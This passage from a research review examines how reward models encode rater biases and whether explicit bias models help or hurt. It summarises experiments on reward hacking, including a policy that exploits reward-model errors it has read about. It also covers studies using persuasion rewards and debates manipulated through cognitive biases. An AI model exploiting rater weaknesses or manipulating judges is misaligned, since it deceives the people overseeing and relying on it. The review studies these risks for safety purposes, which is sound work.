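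Lamparth and colleagues used one calibration setting for all five reward models, as Huang and colleagues had done, and did not tune it. In the original study, policies trained on calibrated rewards had gained roughly 7 to 9.5 points in length-adjusted win rate. A developer could also have caught the problem before choosing any answers by measuring the correlation within each prompt. The re-test is therefore good evidence that a common audit uses the wrong statistic, which is easier to fix than the limitation Lamparth and colleagues go on to prove.

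### What audit data cannot show

They classify a correction by whether it raises or lowers the trained policy's true reward and whether it shifts any other unwanted feature. Audit data can't settle this, as the earlier example shows if we add correctness and treat it as the true reward. The reward model gives length, confidence and correctness a weight of 0.5 each, and a developer removes the weight on length.

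Suppose four developers use this corrected reward model with different starting models. The table adapts the construction in the proof, again with η = 1. The last three columns compare a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
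|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | Success, with another bias made worse |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.25 | −0.10 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | Overcorrection |

All four developers have the same audit data, reward model and correction, so any score they compute from these will be the same. Yet one has improved its policy cleanly and two have made theirs less accurate. Adding test questions, measuring more features or knowing the true reward of every answer in the audit data would not help. The outcomes differ because different features occur together in the four starting models' answers.

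The weighted sums and normal distributions make the example easy to calculate, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. It does require audit data from a source other than the starting model. If the starting model wrote the audit answers and the developer knows η, the developer can estimate what training will do by weighting each answer by exp(ηr). This estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours answers the starting model rarely writes.

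The theorem proves that an audit can mislead, but not how often it will. In an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues discuss, reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their performance in best-of-N and 0.61 with their performance in reinforcement learning. The experiment used other reward models in place of the true reward. An audit is therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy can still produce quite different policies.

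Accuracy tests also don't measure the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving η. Corrections usually change how widely scores vary, so a policy may behave differently only because training pushed it harder or more gently. In the two-feature example, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.5 before and after the correction, so scale can't explain why the drift in confidence doubled.

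The choice of audit data also affects the correction. In one simulation where the true effect of length was curved, the same method estimated a length weight of +1.0 from one set of audit answers and −1.4 from a set of much shorter ones. Correcting with the first estimate lowered the true reward, while correcting with the second raised it.

According to a second theorem, a developer can identify the outcome by training policies on both the original and the corrected reward, then measuring the average true reward and the average of each unwanted feature in their answers. The outcomes are defined by these averages, so the result follows almost directly. The proof assumes that rewards and features are bounded, that no two features duplicate each other, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. The last condition can fail in practice, since a very short answer cannot contain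 many exclamation marks.

The developer also needs a list of unwanted features and a measure of true reward for answers nobody has seen before. The measure is harder to get. A developer who had a reliable one for open-ended answers would hardly need raters, and even Lamparth and colleagues had to use trivia questions instead.

They say that a good result covers only the features on the list, calling it "no substitution within the measured panel". They also acknowledge that averages can hide changes, such as flattery aimed at a few susceptible users. Their definition counts any shift in an unwanted feature as substitution, even a reduction, so a developer should check the direction of each change as well as the label.

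### What published corrections have measured

Lamparth and colleagues searched 30 published works on correcting biases for the measurements that their second theorem requires. None reported all of them.

| Evidence about the policy | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward appeared to fall in at least one setting | 5 |
| Policy improved, but measurements of other unwanted features were missing or incomplete | 12 |
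| The correction's effect on true reward was not isolated or not measured | 13 |

Two of the five works in the first row, by Huang and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues, are there because of the re-test, not their own results. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's answers, the feature that changed in the length-penalty experiment. A method in the second row may well have corrected its target cleanly, but its published results can't confirm that.

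Some of the improvements in the second row are substantial. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early example of the explicit design, discards a separate length component before training the policy, as *ODIN* does. On prompts from Anthropic's ratings data, people preferred the resulting policy to one trained on an ordinary reward model about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, and its answers were shorter. The curve-fitting method of Zhao and colleagues raised length-adjusted win rates in all seven settings they reported, also with shorter answers.

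Other methods change the training data instead of representing the bias separately. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) observe in *RRM* that if 80% of winning answers are longer, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by counting tokens. They add answers written for other prompts to the training data, labelling an answer to the actual question as better than an off-topic one and two off-topic answers as tied. Counting tokens then fails, because a short relevant answer often beats a long irrelevant one. A policy trained on the new reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained on the ordinary one.

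The method needs no list of biases, since it targets anything in an answer that raters might favour regardless of the prompt. However, the original ratings remain in the training data. If raters chose padded answers that addressed the question, a flexible reward model could fit all the labels by rewarding length only when an answer is on topic.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) address this more directly in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They rewrite one of two competing answers to match the other's length without changing its meaning. If such rewrites reverse the reward model's preference more than half the time, they treat the original preference as length bias and train the model on the reversed one. They also create versions of the same length with worse content, so that the model learns to detect missing content. In results cited by Lamparth and colleagues, the length-adjusted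 win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. The new labels still depend on the rewrites preserving meaning, which an automatic classifier checks.

### What a fair comparison would need

These win rates mostly come from AI judges, which may share the biases under test. A comparison between implicit and explicit designs would be more convincing if both reward models learned from the same human ratings, both trained policies with the same algorithm and strength, and the researchers then scored the policies against correct answers. The recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues add several checks:

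- Use at least two unrelated starting models, because the same correction can help one and harm another.
- Measure length, confidence and sycophancy in the policies' own answers, whichever of them the correction targets.
- Report how widely the reward scores vary before and after the correction.
- Fit the correction to audit data from more than one kind of rater, such as people and AI judges, and see whether the outcome changes.
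- Judge the results with something other than the specification that the policy was trained to satisfy.

The studies closest to this standard each lack something important:

| Comparison | What it holds constant | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty (Lamparth and colleagues) | Reward model, starting model and training, with answers checked for accuracy | The penalty was a fixed charge, not a learned model of raters' bias |
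| Re-test of length corrections (Lamparth and colleagues) | Reward models and candidate answers, with maths checked for accuracy | Selection among 64 answers, without training a policy |
| Off-topic answers (Liu and colleagues) | Original ratings and policy training method | No separate model of bias, and results based on judges' preferences |
| Rewritten answers (Kim and colleagues) | Original preference data | No separate model of bias, and results based on an AI judge's preferences |

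Horter and colleagues came closest to a full test. They gave both learners the same labels and training and scored them against known answers, but they simulated the biased labels. In the rubric experiments of Gaebler and colleagues, the neural reward models learned from different data, and Shapira and colleagues never trained a policy with their sycophancy penalty. Repeating the Horter experiment with choices that real raters made under time pressure, on questions with known answers, would provide most of the missing evidence.

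## Could an explicit model of rater bias make manipulation easier?

Developers build bias models so that a policy gains less from misleading raters. But a description of what sways raters would be just as useful to someone who wanted to mislead them. A policy that could read the description could use it too, if training rewarded the policy for winning approval.

### The case against modelling people

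The broadest version of this worry comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay by the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant, who were thinking of highly capable future systems. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures used as proxies for it, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available. They use "human model" to mean a model of those procedures.

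Kumar and Garrabrant argue that an explicit model of rater bias makes people's approval weaker evidence. Suppose a system designs the transit network for a new city. Its developers test it on invented city data, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments. If the system has learned a lot about transport and nothing about its judges, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system had no way to optimise for looking good. If it also models its judges, the design may suit them better than it suits the city. They compare this to an exam. A student who practises only on past papers may do very well, but the higher the mark, the weaker it is as evidence of how well the student knows the subject.

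In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, training the policy raised raters' acceptance of wrong programs from 29.6% to 47.9%. If half of the policy's programs are correct and raters accept 80% of the correct ones, an accepted program is correct 73% of the time before training and 63% after. Developers can therefore learn less from raters' approval, even though the raters are as careful as before.

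Leaving out human models wouldn't remove the problem entirely. If developers reject designs that look bad and rework the system until its designs look good, they are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker because it acts only when developers revise the system, not throughout the system's own search for an answer.

Their other main concern is that developers could make mistakes when building the system. Knowing how people think makes it easier to predict which errors they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. A system that models people accurately is therefore close "in design space" to one that manipulates them, and a small bug could turn the first into the second. Their toy example is an objective with the wrong sign.

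We can calculate the effect of applying a rater-bias model with the wrong sign. Suppose the base model pads 30% of its answers and the optimisation strength η is 4. In the padded example, the ordinary reward favours the padded answer by 0.2, which includes a length bonus of 0.6 that a developer means to subtract.

| What training rewards | Padded minus short | Padded answers after training |
|---|---|---|
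| Ordinary reward minus the length bonus, as intended | −0.4 | 8% |
| Ordinary reward | +0.2 | 49% |
| The length bonus alone | +0.6 | 83% |
| Ordinary reward plus the length bonus, by mistake | +0.8 | 91% |

A developer would soon notice a policy that padded nine answers in ten, but one that was overconfident just as often would be harder to spot, because people often can't tell when confidence is misplaced.

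Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their arguments as decisive. They accept that there is no obvious way to specify useful tasks without referring to what people want. Even apparently neutral tasks carry some information about people. For example, a transit network has to suit its passengers, and a puzzle reflects whoever set it. They conclude that developers should model humans either very well or not at all, and should decide which early.

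### Ordinary reward models are human models too

The essay's example of a human model is a highly accurate learned predictor of whether people will approve of a described outcome. An ordinary reward model is much the same, since it predicts which answer raters will prefer. The argument therefore counts against both designs, and leaving the raters' biases unlabelled doesn't avoid the problem.

The explicit design may even have an advantage when it works. An ordinary reward model trains the policy to win approval, including approval that comes from bias. Training on the true-reward estimate r alone steers the policy toward what raters would want on reflection, so their approval of the resulting answers should remain better evidence that the answers are good. This requires separating r from the bias b correctly, and ratings alone can't establish that the split is correct.

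However, the explicit design also isolates b, whereas the ordinary score combines the raters' weaknesses with their good judgment. In the padded example, that judgment cancels two-thirds of the length bonus. Someone who has b can train a policy on the weaknesses alone, which accounts for the difference between 49% and 83% in the table.

If a developer uses the same bias model to train a policy and to test it, the test will miss the same errors as the training. An independent check needs raters or a bias model not used in training.

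### Rohin Shah's replies

In a later conversation with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant gave a reason for caution that the essay had left out and that now seemed the strongest. Overseers who inspect a system's internals might learn to tell whether it is thinking about physics or people. Garrabrant was much less hopeful that they could distinguish modeling people for a legitimate purpose from modeling people to manipulate them, so it would be easier to forbid thinking about people altogether.

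Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation, and that developers might therefore be wise to avoid some tasks. But Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and much less on whether people supply the feedback. Answering physics questions requires little modeling of people even if people train the system, whereas selling products requires a great deal of it however the system learns.

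Shah partly conceded this point to Garrabrant. Feedback that also covers how a system reached its results carries much more information about the people who give it than feedback on the results alone. Shah guessed that such feedback might increase what a physics system learns about people tenfold, but would add only about 1% for a system that does marketing. Shah said the tenfold figure was made up.

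Shah also doubted the alternative of avoiding human models. A system that knows nothing about people would struggle to deceive them, which offers some protection if it is only somewhat more capable than they are. A far more capable system could learn about people quickly once it had a reason to, and it would have had less human guidance about how to reason. Shah thought a plan based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as one that avoided human models. Garrabrant argued that avoiding them carried different kinds of risk and that both approaches deserved attention, but did not claim that avoiding them would probably work.

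A chat assistant is closer to the salesperson than to the physicist, because its task is to write answers that people find useful. If Shah is right, it will learn a lot about people no matter which reward its developers use, and a separate bias model in the reward will add little to what it learns. Garrabrant's point about oversight still applies to whatever the assistant learns, but it applies less to a bias model that runs as a separate program, because developers already know what that program is for and can inspect it.

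*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) treats a model of rater bias as a possible safeguard. The paper says that rater bias affects every method of human oversight. Developers can try to avoid situations where bias is extreme, or they can correct for it by "inverting" a model of human behaviour, which means working back from what people chose to what they wanted. The paper calls learning the relevant biases "an ambitious approach" and cites the experiments with simulated demonstrators that Shah led in 2019.

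The DeepMind paper's short section on human biases does not raise the concern that a model of rater bias could help a policy manipulate people. It warns that new biases may matter as AI systems improve and their answers become harder to rate, so a bias model would need regular updating. The paper says that DeepMind will concentrate on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them, so a bias model is not the company's main plan. Human judges also bring their biases to a debate.

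### A policy that read about its reward model's errors

These arguments are mostly about systems that don't exist yet. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, tested what a policy does with a written description of its reward model's weaknesses, which is closer to current practice.

The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate or penalising health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. Another language model then wrote 522,670 documents about these errors, including research abstracts, company memos and chat logs. The documents stressed that users did not like the resulting answers. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on these documents. On multiple-choice questions about their contents, the trained model assigned an average probability of 90%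 to the correct answer, compared with 42% for the original model.

The next two stages trained the policy to exploit 47 of the errors. The policy first imitated about 74,000 example answers, many of which contained such errors. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for each of the 47 it exploited. The researchers held out the other five, which included ending a poem with a rhyme about the task and not mentioning climate change in answers about the environment. The table shows how often the policy exploited an error when it had the opportunity.

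| Stage | The 47 rewarded errors | The 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After training on the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitating example answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The documents alone made no clear difference. Reward alone also made little difference. When the researchers skipped the documents and kept the later stages, the policy exploited the five held-out errors only 20% of the time. With both the documents and the later stages, it exploited them 45% of the time, although no stage was meant to reward them.

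The policy also exploited some errors it had not encountered in training. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor a particular feature, such as blocks of code. In other versions, the article attributed the preference to mathematicians, physicists, academic reviewers or language learners. The researchers then asked the policy about a different article. By the end of training, the policy was more likely to add the feature when the preference was attributed to reward models than when it was attributed to one of the other groups. That difference grew by 11 percentage points during training.

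The null result for the documents depends on a marker at the start of each one, which made the model less likely to produce similar text in ordinary conversation. Without the marker, training on the documents alone did increase exploitation. Knowledge can therefore have some effect without reward, and the table may understate that effect.

A few examples of the held-out errors had also slipped into the answers that the policy imitated, which could explain part of the rise. Marks and colleagues checked this by skipping the imitation stage, and exploitation of the held-out errors still increased. This check isn't perfect, because reinforcement learning could reward an answer that contained both a held-out error and a rewarded one.

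The training also encouraged exploitation far more than ordinary training would. The example answers came from a model that the researchers had told to maximise its reward and given private space to plan how. During reinforcement learning, an AI classifier rewarded the policy for each error it exploited, because real reward models give answers like these low scores. The documents described errors in reward models and explicitly ruled out human raters as the cause. A policy might generalise in the same way from a description of raters' weaknesses, but this experiment didn't test that.

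Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with the same documents and a larger open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The better answer in each pair exploited more of the errors. After this training, the model again exploited five held-out errors more.

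Imitating the high-scoring answers without comparing them to worse ones instead made the held-out errors less common than they had been after training on the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their filter for the imitation data was imperfect. It may have left in answers where the policy could have exploited a held-out error but didn't, and imitating those would have taught the policy not to exploit such errors. If so, a policy that knows about an error won't necessarily start exploiting it when similar errors are rewarded.

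The replication was much weaker for new errors described in the prompt. The policy exploited them only slightly more often when the article attributed them to reward models, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

The two experiments are good evidence that a policy can exploit errors that training didn't reward if it has read about them. They don't show that reading alone is enough. They also leave open a case that matters more to a developer who uses a bias model, in which the developer has removed the reward for most known biases but missed a few. Marks and colleagues rewarded 47 errors and tested whether the behavior spread to five others, so it's unclear whether it would have spread to the 47 if they had rewarded only the five.

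### Using a model of people to persuade them

There is more direct evidence on what happens when someone uses a model of people to influence them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

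The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model to predict how far a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, a language model drafted 12 or 20 replies and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect, which is best-of-N sampling with predicted belief change as the reward.

Selection increased the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by an average of 2.3 points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models the average gain was only 0.6 points, and one of the two experiments found no gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for selection to make much difference. They also expect a reward model would do better with a wider range of strategies to choose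 from.

When the reward model selected replies, the proportion of the Llama models' claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. The reward model favoured replies with more factual claims, though it wasn't instructed to favour false ones. Across the experiments, the conditions that produced the most claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its accuracy fell but it didn't become significantly more persuasive. The falsehoods therefore look more like a side effect of making so many claims than the reason people changed their minds. Some of the persuasion may have been reasonable, since people should respond to relevant evidence.

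This worked without anyone writing down what sways people. The reward model produced a single opaque score, as in the implicit design. Written psychological advice to use moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) or deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences) made the model less persuasive than a prompt that said only to be as persuasive as possible. A prompt to supply facts and evidence did best, 2.3 points above the plain prompt.

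Descriptions of specific biases may be more useful for manipulation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. In some debates, one side was given a bias to exploit in its prompt, along with a definition, criteria and example sentences. The four biases were giving too much weight to early information, overlooking logical fallacies, trusting jargon and favouring long arguments. The side given the bias description accused the true culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

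Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect, with a bonus for choosing correctly. The manipulation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the individual biases ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant.

This shift can't be attributed entirely to the written descriptions. The researchers showed each manipulated debate to six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they regenerated it. They did not apply the same selection to debates without a description, so we don't know how much of the shift came from describing a bias and how much from selecting debates that moved the judges. The long-winded arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, which a sensible judge might count in their favour.

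### Who holds the model, and what it is for

The danger of a bias model depends on who can use it and for what. The table compares four uses.

| Use of the bias model | Who can use it | How exploitation could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on ratings | The developer | Biased ratings that pass the filter still shape the reward |
| Term subtracted from the reward | The developer, while the policy receives only scores | The policy finds answers whose appeal the term underestimates |
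| Text the policy can read | The policy | The policy exploits described weaknesses that training never rewarded |
| Target to maximise | Whoever trains the policy or selects its answers | Higher scores mean more influence over people |

A filter gives the policy the least opportunity to exploit the bias model, because the policy never receives the model or any score from it. The risk comes from biased ratings that the filter misses, which would also be there without the filter. Suppose 100 biased raters judge the padded pair and 55 choose the padded answer, compared with 40 of 100 unbiased raters. If the filter removes 5 of the 15 extra choices, the padded answer still wins by 50 to 45, and the reward model learns a gap of about +0.1 instead of +0.2. At η = 12, a policy that began by padding 30% of its answers would end up padding 60%, compared with 83% without the filter.

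A filter is more vulnerable when developers keep collecting ratings of the policy's latest answers, because any tactic that gets past the filter can earn reward in the next round. This happened with the booking policy of Williams and colleagues, and it didn't require the policy to have information about how the filter worked.

When the developer subtracts a bias term, every score the policy receives depends on the bias model, so optimisation can exploit the model's mistakes. For example, if the term underestimates how much raters like a precise-looking statistic, answers with such statistics will keep part of their undeserved extra score. The evidence is mixed. The sycophancy penalty of Gaebler and colleagues worked, but only on a fixed pool of answers, and the length penalty of Lamparth and colleagues made a policy less accurate. The lost accuracy may have been due to bias substitution,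 but it isn't evidence that the policy learned from the penalty how to manipulate raters.

A description of rater bias that the policy can read carries a different risk, because the policy can apply it to situations that training never covered. The experiments with invented errors suggest that this risk is greatest when training still rewards some of the weaknesses described. Liu and colleagues' debate experiment shows that a language model can turn a description of a bias into arguments that persuade people, at least with help from selection. The policy could encounter such a description in its prompt, in a rubric, or in published research that later becomes training data.

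A bias model is most dangerous when it is used as a training target. The policy then doesn't need to understand or infer anything, because the person who sets the target has already chosen to reward influence. The evidence is also strongest for this use, and comes from the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues. Keeping an explicit bias model secret would offer only limited protection, since anyone with enough records of changed opinions could train an opaque one. A developer may also set such a target without meaning to manipulate anyone. *KTO*, for example, trains a policy to increase the value that people perceive.

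### Would a capable policy work it out anyway?

One reply is that withholding a bias model achieves little, because capable policies will find raters' weaknesses without one, as policies already do. Language models also learn from human-written text, including psychology textbooks and research on rater bias. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves say that a system trained on such material is much more likely to develop a model of people than one trained in an artificial virtual world.

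The reply is convincing for biases that are common and easy to discover by accident. A policy that writes thousands of answers will vary their length by chance, and the longer ones will score higher if raters prefer them. A description of length bias would therefore add almost nothing to what the policy learns from the scores.

This argument is less convincing for weaknesses that a policy would rarely find by chance. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, the policy that had not read the documents received the same kind of reward but exploited the held-out errors less than half as often as the policy that had. Those errors were arbitrary, so it had no way to guess them. Real biases are more predictable, so describing them would probably make less difference.

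A description can matter even if it doesn't change the reward. If it makes the policy try a tactic more often, training has more chances to reinforce that tactic. When Marks and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and kept the marker on the documents, the model rarely exploited the described errors. This left reinforcement learning with few examples to reinforce, so they switched to the version without the marker.

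How much a developer gains by keeping a bias model away from the policy therefore depends on what the bias model contains. The training data of every large language model already includes the general finding that people trust confident answers, but it probably doesn't include an estimate of how strongly one company's raters favour confident answers about drug doses, or of which questions they never check.
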